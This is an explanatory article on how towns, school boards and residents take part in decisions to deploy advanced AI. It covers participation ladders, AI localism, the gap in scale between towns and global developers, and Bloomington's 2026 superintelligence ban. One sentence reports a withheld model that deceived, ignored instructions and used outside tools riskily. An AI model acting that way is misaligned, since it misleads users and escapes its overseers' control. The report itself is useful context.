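# Community involvement in decisions to deploy advanced AI

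## Which decisions put an AI system into use, and who makes them

Community involvement in AI deployment means that towns, counties, school districts, tribes and groups of residents take part in deciding whether, where and on what terms an AI system goes into use. A few companies build the most capable systems and offer them to the whole world at once, but people encounter the effects in particular places, such as a farm beside a data center, a classroom that uses a chatbot or a crossing used by driverless cars. The central question is how much a body with authority over one place can decide about a system released everywhere.

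### Models, systems, developers and deployers

An advanced AI system is a general-purpose AI model near the current limit of capability, or a product, agent or machine that depends on comparable AI. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A town council usually deals with a product in which the model is one component, often one that the seller can replace.

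The developer is the company that builds an AI system and decides on its release. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a city, a hospital or a taxi operator. The European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Under its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses it under its own authority for anything beyond personal activity. A school district that licenses a chatbot for its classrooms is therefore a deployer, but a teacher who asks the chatbot for a recipe at home is not. One company can hold both roles, such as a robotaxi firm that writes the driving software and runs the cars.

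Since a presidential order in September 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so residents will see the new term in government notices. The order changed no statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Five deployment decisions

A deployment decision is a choice to start, expand, change, or end the use of an AI system. Five kinds are common, and different people make them.

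The first decision is release, when the developer makes a model available, either as a file that anyone can download and run or through its own servers. A developer may also use a model only inside the company, where outsiders know least about it, according to Bengio and colleagues. In the United States, no public authority has to agree to a release. Five leading American laboratories let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models beforehand, and the office had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Those agreements are voluntary, as is the scheme that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, under which companies may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release. A previous draft had allowed 90 days, according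 to WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order rules out any mandatory licence. State and local authorities are possible recipients of the models under the scheme, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), but they have no say over release.

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*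 (2026). None of the four layers includes a role for towns, states or residents' groups.

Residents would notice little of a release beyond an app answering differently. Finding out what the government tested is harder still, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. State law gives residents somewhat more information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries it out to matter well beyond the state. Developers that publish this information still decide for themselves whether to release a model. Anthropic, for example, made its own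 decision to limit the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of the model's skill at breaking into software, though town halls and hospitals run the kind of software at risk.

A developer or a data center company chooses where to put the computers that run a model. In much of the United States, a county or city must then approve the site if the land needs rezoning or a special permit. If the land already has the right zoning, the company may need only routine building permits, with no vote. Utilities and state regulators settle the power supply. Residents notice the choice of site more than any other decision, through hearing notices, trucks, power lines and the noise of cooling equipment. But the local permit covers only the building, and the same model can serve the town from a data center in another state.

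A public body that buys an AI product becomes a deployer. Councils, hospital boards and school boards usually vote on contracts above a set sum and leave smaller ones to staff. They may have nothing to vote on when an AI feature arrives in an update to software the body already licenses. Residents tend to learn about a system only after officials have chosen it. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes Joe Clark, who lost a food service job in the pandemic and had to prove his identity on a state website that did not work fully on a smartphone, his only way online. The agency had no staff to help him. The website was much simpler than an advanced AI system, but officials had likewise chosen it before he knew it existed. Helsinki and Amsterdam try to address this problem with public registers that describe the algorithms in municipal use and take comments on them.

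Who decides about AI machines in a public place depends on the machine. A city generally controls its own cameras and police. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and agencies from using facial recognition (The GovLab, *What does AI Localism look like in action?*, 2022). Driverless cars in the United States are mostly licensed by the states, and many state legislatures have barred cities from adding their own rules. Inside a private building, the owner decides. Residents can at least see these machines, and can usually see who operates them.

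Changing or withdrawing a system after launch is the least visible of the five decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers keep adjusting a system in use through further training and new connections to outside data. A product that a school board approved in the spring may therefore behave differently in the autumn, under the same name and contract. EU law distinguishes "withdrawal", which stops further supply, from "recall", which takes the system back from deployers or disables it. A deployer can always stop using a product, but it cannot make the developer keep hosting an old version. The developer, in turn, cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. The essay *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, on the OECD's AI policy site, reports from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines that even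 projects with close community involvement in design often hand control back to the builders at launch.

### The kinds of community body

A community body is a group that acts for the people of one place. An elected council gets its authority from voters and, in the United States, from the powers that the state grants to local government. It can pass ordinances, spend money and refuse permits. Appointed commissions, such as planning boards or privacy commissions, have whatever powers the council or legislature has delegated, which may be a binding vote on permits or only a right to comment. A school board, usually elected, governs the schools of one district under state law, including many of their purchases. Its authority is generally limited to the schools and does not cover the chatbot on a pupil's own phone.

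In the United States, a tribal government's sovereignty is older than the country and does not come from any state, although Congress can limit it. Indigenous communities have also used authority that does not depend on land. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives the example of language technologies in which the community decides who may license its recordings and for what purposes.

A panel chosen by lot is not elected and usually has no legal powers. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, base its legitimacy on random selection, broad representation and enough time to learn and weigh trade-offs. Its effect depends on whoever convened it. A residents' group has the least formal standing of all, and its influence comes from organisation, publicity and lawsuits. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza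 Towers, a rent-stabilised complex in Brooklyn, planned to replace the tenants' keys with facial recognition. According to Gilman, the tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. The tenants had no right to be consulted, and their win applied only to that landlord's buildings.

An elected body does not necessarily represent everyone in its area. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein quoted an argument about Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor Brooklyn district of 450,000 people. The district had received no urban renewal money in the program's first 15 years, although its residents could vote in city elections like other New Yorkers.

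### Degrees of influence

Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) introduced the standard measure of community participation. She had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything "participation". Her ladder has eight rungs, ranked by how much power citizens have over the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only stage participation to win support or to "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because residents may hear, speak and even advise while officials keep the decision. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

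For deployment decisions the ladder reduces to four degrees:

- Being informed means that residents learn of a decision.
- Being consulted means that someone asks their view and may ignore it.
- Giving advice that must be answered means that the decider has to reply in public, with reasons.
- Approving or refusing means that the decision cannot go ahead without their consent.

Only a community's approval or refusal is binding; other forms of involvement are advisory. Advice that decision-makers must answer does not exactly match any rung on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. It is close to placation, but adds a duty to reply. That duty has some value because Arnstein complained that officials could judge for themselves whether advice was legitimate or feasible.

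Her cases show why the degrees of participation matter and where they mislead. In Providence, residents noticed that a plan put four playgrounds in the white half of a neighborhood and two in the black half. An official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan. In Denver, consultation alone worked. Planners wanted to teach residents to avoid expensive local shops, residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed checks, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. A low degree of participation can produce a good result, but only if officials are willing to listen.

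Arnstein refused to call any Model City an example of citizen control, because the city council had the final veto in all of them. This included New Haven, where a neighborhood corporation held 11 of 21 seats on the planning board and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. She also warned that a ladder of real-world participation might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

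Public involvement in AI ranks low on this measure. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts ordinary users at informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the same tokenistic middle of the scale when they come without an enforceable right. The OECD essay cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which only consulted people, and on narrow details. Mushkani mapped 131 projects and found more community-led and co-designed work, but he included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which leaves out much of the weakest practice. He also searched mainly in English and German and focused on public, civic and humanitarian projects, which largely excludes the most widely used commercial models.

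### AI localism

Verhulst and Sloane (2020) named the idea that local bodies should govern AI "AI localism" in *Realising 'AI localism' potential*. They observed that national AI strategies were mostly plans for winning a competition, with little about rules, and that cities such as New York, Toronto and Yokohama were filling that gap. The term extends "New Localism", which Bruce Katz and Jeremy Nowak had used for cities taking on social and environmental problems. The GovLab, the New York University center that Verhulst co-founded, later defined AI localism as the actions that local decision-makers take to address the use of AI within a city or region, including laws, task forces, public committees and locally built tools. The GovLab's database held 153 cases by 2025.

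Verhulst and Sloane saw closeness to the problem as the advantage of AI localism, but they warned that local interests could capture decisions and that local rules could be incompatible. They did not argue that cities should replace nations in governing AI, and calling a decision AI localism does not mean it is a good one. In 2020 they praised the Toronto coalition that had pressed Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, into accepting six guidelines for a district full of sensors. The company cancelled the project that May, and in *AI Localism in Practice*, Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst cite the city's decision to invite the company as a case of local government going wrong.

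The definition speaks of the *use* of AI in a place, and that is also where local power is found. Communities can refuse most often when something needs local land or local public money, and hardly ever when a developer releases or alters a model. In the United States, in December 2026, their usual position is this:

| Decision | Being informed | Being consulted | Advice that must be answered | Approving or refusing |
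|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | In part, through developers' publications | Rarely, if the developer invites it | No | No |
| Siting the computers | Usually, by public notice | Usually, at a hearing | In some places | Often, if the site needs rezoning or a special permit |
| Purchase by a public body | Uneven | Sometimes, at a public meeting | Where local law provides for it | Yes, if the contract comes to a vote |
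| AI machines in a public place | Usually, if only by seeing them | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes for a city's own equipment; seldom for driverless cars |
| Changing or withdrawing a system | Rarely | Rarely | No | Only by ending the body's own use |

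## The gap in scale between a local body and a global developer

A town's powers stop at its boundary, but the model behind its chatbot serves people in most of the world. Ecologists studied this kind of mismatch before AI researchers did. Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) called it a scale mismatch, using examples from southern Africa and the southern United States. They suggested that many failures in managing natural resources arise because people manage at one scale while the ecological process works at another. For instance, a park authority might control one stretch of a river while farmers far upstream decide how much water reaches it.

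A difference in size is a mismatch in their sense only if it makes part of the system stop working or disappear, or makes people waste effort. A mismatch can also be one of timescale. Oaks and elephants live long and breed slowly, so they need steady policies that are hard to fit into five- or six-year terms of office, according to the SARAS Institute (2020), a South American research center.

The direction of the gap matters too. Cumming and Dobbs compared permits with ecological data from the Great Barrier Reef in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales* (2020). They found that the permits typically applied at larger scales than the ecological patterns, and proposed that effective management is broader than the thing it manages. A town that wants to govern a general-purpose model has the opposite mismatch, because the model is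 used far beyond the town's jurisdiction.

For AI, scale mismatch means the gap between the area a body has power over and the area where what it wants to govern operates. Its five parts are reach, money, information, speed, and effects that cross borders.

### A town of 80,000

Suppose a town of 80,000 people wants a change in ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, up from 1 billion 60 days before, according to Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*. If every resident used ChatGPT every week, the town would make up less than 0.007% of its users. At the recent rate of growth, ChatGPT gains another 80,000 users about every 35 minutes. OpenAI's method can count one person more than once, through several accounts or devices, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out. But even if only half of the 1.2 billion were separate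 people, the town's share would be about 0.013%.

A town that fined a developer $2,500 for every day it violated an ordinance would collect $912,500 over a year. OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four such quarters would total about $68 billion.

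| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a recent quarter | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Four such quarters | $40 billion | $67.8 billion |
| A year of fines as a share of that | 0.0023% | 0.0013% |
| Time the company needs to take in $912,500 | about 12 minutes | about 7 minutes |

Revenue is a rough measure of scale. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half from the second quarter to the third, so the annual figure is probably too low. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also made an operating loss that quarter.

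The fines look larger compared with the company's revenue from the town alone. OpenAI's revenue comes to about $33 a year for each weekly user. At that rate, 80,000 users bring in about $2.7 million, and the fines would equal a third of that. This estimate is crude, since Americans probably pay more than the average user and much of the revenue comes from businesses. Still, it suggests that fines of this size might persuade a company to stop serving a small town, which would hurt residents who rely on the product. They would be unlikely to persuade it to change the product for everyone else.

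These sums leave out several things. A judge can order a company to stop doing something and, if it ignores the order, impose penalties and raise them until it complies. Bad publicity can cost a company more than any fine. The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers won against their landlord even though they could not fine it. Other towns may copy the ordinance or join forces with the first one. But the town also has to pay its own lawyers, and one long lawsuit could cost more than a year of fines brings in.

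### Information, speed and borders

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, or one for every 15 residents of the imagined town. The company's advantage is that those employees can see what data went into a model and how it performed in tests, while town officials see mainly what the company publishes. Few towns employ anyone who could evaluate a model. Residents know things that the developer does not, such as whether the transcription software at the clinic mishears the local accent, but developers seldom have a reason to ask about one town.

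Local government is also slow compared with the release of new models. In many American cities a council must read an ordinance at two meetings and then wait, often 30 days, for it to take effect. Drafting and hearings may add months. A competitive purchase of software commonly takes half a year or more. Suppose the town began in June 2026 to write rules for chatbots in its offices, and the rules took effect in December. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free ChatGPT users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. In September it released GPT-6.1 Sol and introduced "dots", agents that act without waiting for a prompt. By early December, Mediasat reported, dots were on by default for organisations with an Enterprise licence. If the town had such a licence, its rules for a program that answers questions would have to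 cover one that also watches calendars and, with the user's permission, signs in to websites. Rules about a use, such as who may see residents' records, would probably have stayed useful longer than rules about a product.

Developers can also change release decisions at short notice. In September OpenAI dropped the planned debut of a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, one day before its annual conference. The model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to deceive, and sometimes used outside tools even when this was risky, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. A council that met every two weeks could not have taken part in such a decision even if OpenAI had invited it.

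The effects of AI cross a town's border in both directions. The town can keep a chatbot out of its offices, but it cannot stop a scammer abroad from using the same model to write to the town's pensioners. A town that welcomes a badly tested AI system also exposes its neighbors, who had no vote on the decision. Cumming and colleagues concluded that remedies for scale mismatches usually require institutions to change at more than one level. Even a perfect town ordinance would therefore solve only part of the problem.

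### Why participation and scale pull apart

Researchers on participatory AI, in which the people a system affects help to shape it, came to the same difficulty by another road. Their methods grew up around workshops and design sessions for one application in one place. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, compared these methods with the way companies build commercial AI and found three fault lines:

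- Companies develop centrally, while community projects distribute the work.
- Companies calculate who "the public" is, for example by drawing a sample or sorting users into groups, while a community decides for itself who belongs to it.
- Companies value public input as a means, such as a better product, while the participatory tradition holds that people should have a say for its own sake.

The town of 80,000 fits badly on each count. A developer sees its residents as scattered accounts, and the developer's data does not show what they want as a town.

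Young and colleagues do not regard the conflict as permanent. In their view, scale reflects not only a system's size but also how much someone has invested in carrying it from one setting to another. Companies have paid for the infrastructure to do this, and participation would need infrastructure of its own. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and nobody has put anything comparable into public participation. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Young adds that companies would also gain from investing in participation, because affected people can direct developers toward problems that exist in practice.

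Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, are less hopeful about outside influence on the model itself. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. They reviewed how developers and researchers had invited outside input, such as by paying workers to rank pairs of answers, having about 1,000 American adults vote on principles for an Anthropic model, and asking outside experts to try to make models misbehave. For each, they examined the goal, the stakes, who took part and in what form. In almost every case, participants could influence adjustments to a model but had no say over whether the company built it, what data it used or where it was sold.

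Suresh and colleagues call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two causes for it. First, a few companies control the models and have little reason to share that control, since they answer to shareholders and accept little liability for what happens downstream. Second, participation works best on concrete questions, while a foundation model is supposed to suit every context. In their example, a high-school teacher is an expert when asked about a tutoring program in their own classroom, but has to guess at distant situations when asked whether "being respectful" matters more in a language model than "conveying clear intentions".

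The review covers a hand-picked set of projects from the early years of these models, so it cannot prove that developers could never offer more than they had by then. Of the two causes, generality is harder to remove. New laws could change a company's incentives, but a model owned by a government or an open-source community would still need some central body to run it and would still serve people with incompatible wishes. Suresh and colleagues disagree here with Young and colleagues, who expect investment to ease the tension.

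Their answer is to add layers above the model:

| Layer | What it contains | Who could shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | Mainly the developer |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tests, rules and complaint procedures for one field, such as health care | Nonprofits, local governments, unions, advocacy groups |
| Surface | One product in one setting | The people that product affects, who can also refuse it |

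Medical transcription shows how this might work. A program that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes must handle many accents without introducing medical errors. The developer knows too little about the patients to guarantee this, and a single clinic has too few recordings to test it. Under the proposal, patient organisations would pool recordings from their communities, train a shared speech model and keep auditing it for the risks each community had named. A clinic would then start with a tested tool, and its patients and staff would decide whether to use it at all.

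In the journalism example, the influence runs the other way, from the subfloor down to the foundation. One writer who objects to a developer's use of their articles has no leverage, but a union could gather its members' work into a single collection and license it only for payment. In the finance example, cardholders use hotlines and spot checks to report payments that an AI model has wrongly blocked.

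All three cases are hypothetical, but Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They also list problems they cannot solve. Nobody knows who would be responsible when a harm passes through all three layers. A subfloor with a wide remit, such as the whole English language, could become as centralised as the developer. Participation also takes time from people who may have little to spare.

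A town can already refuse to buy a product. Under the proposal, it would also gain a share in a subfloor if it works with others, but it would gain almost no say over release.

### What later research adds

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that alignment, the stage of training in which a developer steers a language model toward the behavior it wants, cannot be neutral between communities. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2022 that no system could match everyone's preferences at once. Anthropic used only one principle from its public vote in later models, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. Peter and Devlin want communities to align models for particular uses, and they point out that developers partly make this possible when they publish their models for download. Suresh and colleagues had doubted that openness would help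 much, because few institutions can afford to run such models at scale. That cost is a smaller obstacle for a library that wants a small assistant than for a city that wants to serve everyone.

Some questions should have the same answer in every town. In *AI governance through fractal scaling*, Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) write that if a user asks whether education is harmful to women, the answer should be "no" everywhere because human rights are universal. But they argue that control over who profits from AI requires local power. Their division is useful because it sorts questions by subject instead of treating one level of government as best for everything.

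The scale argument has the most trouble explaining failures in places where there was no gap in scale. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three local cases: a tool that scores families in child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; a police camera program in Detroit; and Oakland's ordinance on police surveillance. A local government had full authority in each place. In Allegheny, the choices that mattered came before any community process began, and in Detroit, a fully documented process changed nothing. Only Oakland's residents, who could rely on an ordinance, partly avoided these failures.

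Pandey and Saxena blame what they call the legibility trap. Officials record participation in forms they can count and audit, such as attendance and coded comments. A demand not to deploy the system at all does not fit those forms, so it goes unrecorded. They quote Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit and described herself as "beyond exhausted".

Three cases, chosen because they differ, cannot show how common the trap is, and the documents reveal little of what officials said in private. But the cases do show that a body with full local power can still consult residents and ignore them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks each contribution and its influence on a system, across suppliers and over time, because existing frameworks rarely tie community input to changes. By Pandey and Saxena's reasoning,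 such a ledger would help people who want a system altered but do little for those who don't want the system at all.

### Arguments for local power

The simplest argument for community involvement is that people should have a say in what affects them. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city" and treat AI as infrastructure that the public should help to govern, rather than as a product that experts design. The argument is strong for a camera on a street corner, which mostly affects the people who live nearby. It is weaker for the release of a model, because a billion other users should also have a say, and a town's fair share of the decision is very small.

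Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, and the European Union has written it into its treaties. A school district can judge whether a chatbot suits its classrooms, but not whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and one district's refusal would not reduce that risk. Subsidiarity is therefore a reason for local control over how a model is used and against local control over whether it is released.

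Verhulst and Chwalisz stress the importance of local knowledge. The same medical system may raise different questions of value in different places, and outsiders tend to miss them. Participants in the research for *Lost in Translation* (2026) described AI governance systems that impose standards at odds with local norms and override local law. Local knowledge can also improve the technology. *The urban right to AI* lists a project in which farmers and modellers built computer models together to restore grazing land. Verhulst and Chwalisz also expect trust to grow when residents can observe and influence a decision. They call the result a social license, meaning informal consent that a community can withdraw.

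Cities also learn from each other's attempts. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) found that cities vary and experiment more in their use of AI than other levels of American government, running small deployments and short pilots and expanding only what works. A failed pilot in one city costs far less than a failed national program. A city can apply what it has learned each time it buys a system by writing auditor access and limits on use into the contract, as *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) recommends.

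### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to local control is that its effects spill over. A town that refuses a system may push it into a neighboring town, and a town that accepts one may impose risks on people who never voted there. Defenders of local power can reply that a higher government should set minimum rules and let towns be stricter. This works for AI used in a camera or a classroom, but it concedes that some decisions must be made outside the town.

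Critics also doubt that a town council knows enough to judge advanced AI systems. Councils regulate buildings and restaurants without being engineers or cooks, but they can hire inspectors for those, and few inspectors exist for advanced AI. The need for expertise depends on the question. Parents are as qualified as anyone to decide whether a chatbot may read pupils' essays, since that is mostly a matter of values. But a town needs help from a university, the state or other towns to find out whether the chatbot leaks what it reads. Mushkani notes that the tension between local fit and scale is sharper where a system operates across jurisdictions with unequal capacity, and without such help the richest towns would get the best protection.

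Companies object that differing local rules create a patchwork. The United States has tens of thousands of counties, cities and townships, and a developer could not train a different model for each. This objection seems to me decisive in practice against rules about the model itself, because the company would probably ignore small places or leave them. It is much weaker against rules about use. A town that forbids its own staff to enter medical records into a chatbot requires nothing of the developer. Makers of building materials have also long sold into places with different building codes, though at some cost.

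The people who take part may not be representative of the town. Local elections in the United States often draw a small minority of eligible voters, and speakers at hearings tend to be older than their neighbors and more likely to own their homes. Choosing residents by lot corrects much of this, which is why Verhulst and Chwalisz favor it. But a panel chosen this way usually only advises the council, which is itself elected on low turnout. A town can ease the problem by requiring the council to respond to the panel, though few towns have let a panel make the decision.

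### Local assemblies or a global one

Before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, several groups proposed a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI, which would gather ordinary people from around the world. The proposal addresses the gap in scale on the principle that a model that reaches everyone should be discussed by people from everywhere, including countries that have no influence over any developer.

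Verhulst and Chwalisz opposed spending heavily on a global assembly, mainly because no global public authority could enforce its recommendations. They also expected its advice to be vague, citing the global assembly on climate, whose declaration contained seven one-sentence statements, including one that all governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. They found it hard to name any concrete effect of the climate assembly beyond a worthwhile experience for the participants. They would put the money into local and regional assemblies, training for local officials and residents, and data rules that respect local norms.

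Chwalisz founded an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, so she doubts only their use at the global level, not the method itself. The complaint about vagueness matches the teacher's difficulty that Suresh and colleagues describe, since a group that must speak for the whole world has few concrete questions to answer. But one assembly on climate is weak evidence, and a global assembly with a narrow question, such as what tests a model should pass before release, might do better.

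The complaint about enforcement applies to local assemblies as well. An assembly in a town of 80,000 can advise a council that has real power over the town's contracts, but it has no more power than a global assembly to make OpenAI delay a model. Verhulst and Chwalisz partly recognise this, because their list of better alternatives includes assemblies on European Union policy, which are not local. In practice they want an assembly attached to an authority that can act on its advice. For a classroom chatbot, that authority is a school board. For the release of a model, which no town has the authority to control, it may be a national government or the European Commission, which enforces law across 27 countries.

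## Local laws against an AI system, and the higher laws that override them

In 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, a city of about 80,000 people, tried to ban artificial superintelligence within its limits. Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost everything and could improve itself. A local ban like this can work only if the city is able to enforce it and no higher government has forbidden it.

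### Bloomington in 2026

Dave Rollo, the council member behind the ban, had already proposed a resolution in 2023 calling for a moratorium on general AI until its alignment with human values was certain. He withdrew it after an hour of debate, once the university had commented on it, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. In 2026 he contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers work on AI for human betterment, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). On June 10 the council passed a new resolution 9–0.

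Bloomington Common Council's resolution *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly lists reasons for alarm, including warnings from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of catastrophe. It urges Indiana's members of Congress to restrict the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and then surpasses people in every domain, unless its safety is guaranteed, and asks other local governments to join in. Mayor Kerry Thomson signed the resolution, which required action only from the city clerk, who sent copies to the state legislature, the governor, the congressional delegation and the president.

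Rollo's next measure, Ordinance 2026-29, was binding. He introduced it in October, and the council amended it and passed it 7–0 on November 4, with two of the nine members absent. The clerk presented it to the mayor at 5:13 p.m. on November 9, according to Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. Under Indiana law, an ordinance counts as vetoed if the mayor neither approves nor vetoes it within ten days. On the last afternoon of that period, Thomson announced that she would not sign.

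The council could still override her with six votes. Indiana law allows the attempt only at the first regular or special meeting after the mayor's ten days, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*. For the AI ban, the next regular meeting was on December 2. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, one more than an override required, but if fewer than six voted to override at that meeting, the ordinance would fail and Rollo would have to start again with a new one. He seemed ready to do so, telling Askins on the day of the veto that he hoped to work with the mayor on a version she might sign.

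### The ban, part by part

A workable ban needs a definition of the banned thing, a forbidden act, ways to detect and prove a breach, a meaningful penalty, and some way to end. Bloomington's ordinance had problems with nearly all of these.

Bloomington's definition covered technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Requiring both abilities was meant to protect ordinary software. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a broader federal bill, which has not become law. The bill covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of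 humanity. Today's models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks already, so the bill might cover them. Bloomington's narrower definition avoids this problem, but a city official would find it harder to apply because nobody agrees on what "vastly" means or how to measure it.

Rollo, who sponsored the ban, told Indiana Public Media that AI does a growing share of the training of new AI, and that superintelligence would appear when the share reached about 100%. He therefore thought that nobody could yet be violating the ban. However, only the developer can observe the share of training done by AI, and a model trained entirely by other models might still be a poor one. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who works on cybersecurity, thought the technology might already exist. He compared the ordinance to a ban on drugs that are "too strong".

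This disagreement matters in court because American judges can strike down a law that is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. It also matters to businesses. Thomson said unnecessary barriers could discourage entrepreneurs and researchers from investing in Bloomington. Rollo had already told the council on November 18 that the ordinance was "emphatically not" about what local firms or the university use. A judge would give his assurance little weight if the ordinance's wording covered more than he intended.

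Bloomington's law banned distributing superintelligence in the city or deploying it on the premises of any resident or business. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quoted that wording from a post by Peter Jensen, president of the Safe AI Forever Institute, which campaigned for the ban. A company with no servers in Indiana could thus break the law by letting someone in Bloomington use superintelligence through its app. Building superintelligence anywhere remained legal. The city council had asked Congress in June to stop development, which a city cannot do itself.

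The council also removed possible fines for users. "We're not going after the users," Rollo said, adding that he had always meant to target developers and deployers. But an ordinary local business can be both a user and a deployer. A dentist who subscribes to an AI receptionist uses the developer's product and also deploys it to the patients who call. Unless the final text settled which role counts, the dentist could not be sure of being exempt.

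Mayor Kerry Thomson's main concern was how Bloomington would detect violations of the ordinance. A superintelligent model would run in a distant data center, and people in the city would use it online. Thomson said the city might need to monitor private digital activity to find a violation, which was "especially troubling" after its recent work to strengthen protections against government surveillance, according to WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026).

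Three weeks before the AI vote, the same council unanimously banned automated license plate readers and third-party surveillance cameras. That ordinance is a useful comparison because it covers equipment the city pays for. Officials knew how many devices there were: 11 plate readers, which were already gone; four downtown cameras; and four mobile units in storage. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, a co-sponsor, expected the downtown cameras to come down within 60 days if the mayor signed, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026). The ban's effects were clear but limited, because it does not apply to the university's police or the state police, who also use plate readers.

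Cate wanted the council to spend its effort on measures like this. He asked whether Bloomington had a privacy ombudsman, strict policies for road cameras, or guidance for the police and the staff who buy digital technology. He agreed that AI poses serious risks and that governments should regulate it, but he objected to a city taking on the part of the problem it was least able to affect.

As RedState pointed out, an officer who saw a suspicious program on a shop's computer would have no way of knowing whether the software behind it met the definition, and the council had not explained how the city would test that software or obtain it from a company in another state. An Indiana city has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, but it would still need evidence of what the model can do and how it improves itself, which the developer holds. At best, the city could expect to have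 the developer's own announcement or a published government test. A redrafted ordinance could rely on these by covering only systems that the developer or a federal agency has classed as superintelligent. The city would then not have to define superintelligence or prove that a system met the definition, but the ban would have no effect until the developer or agency classed a system that way.

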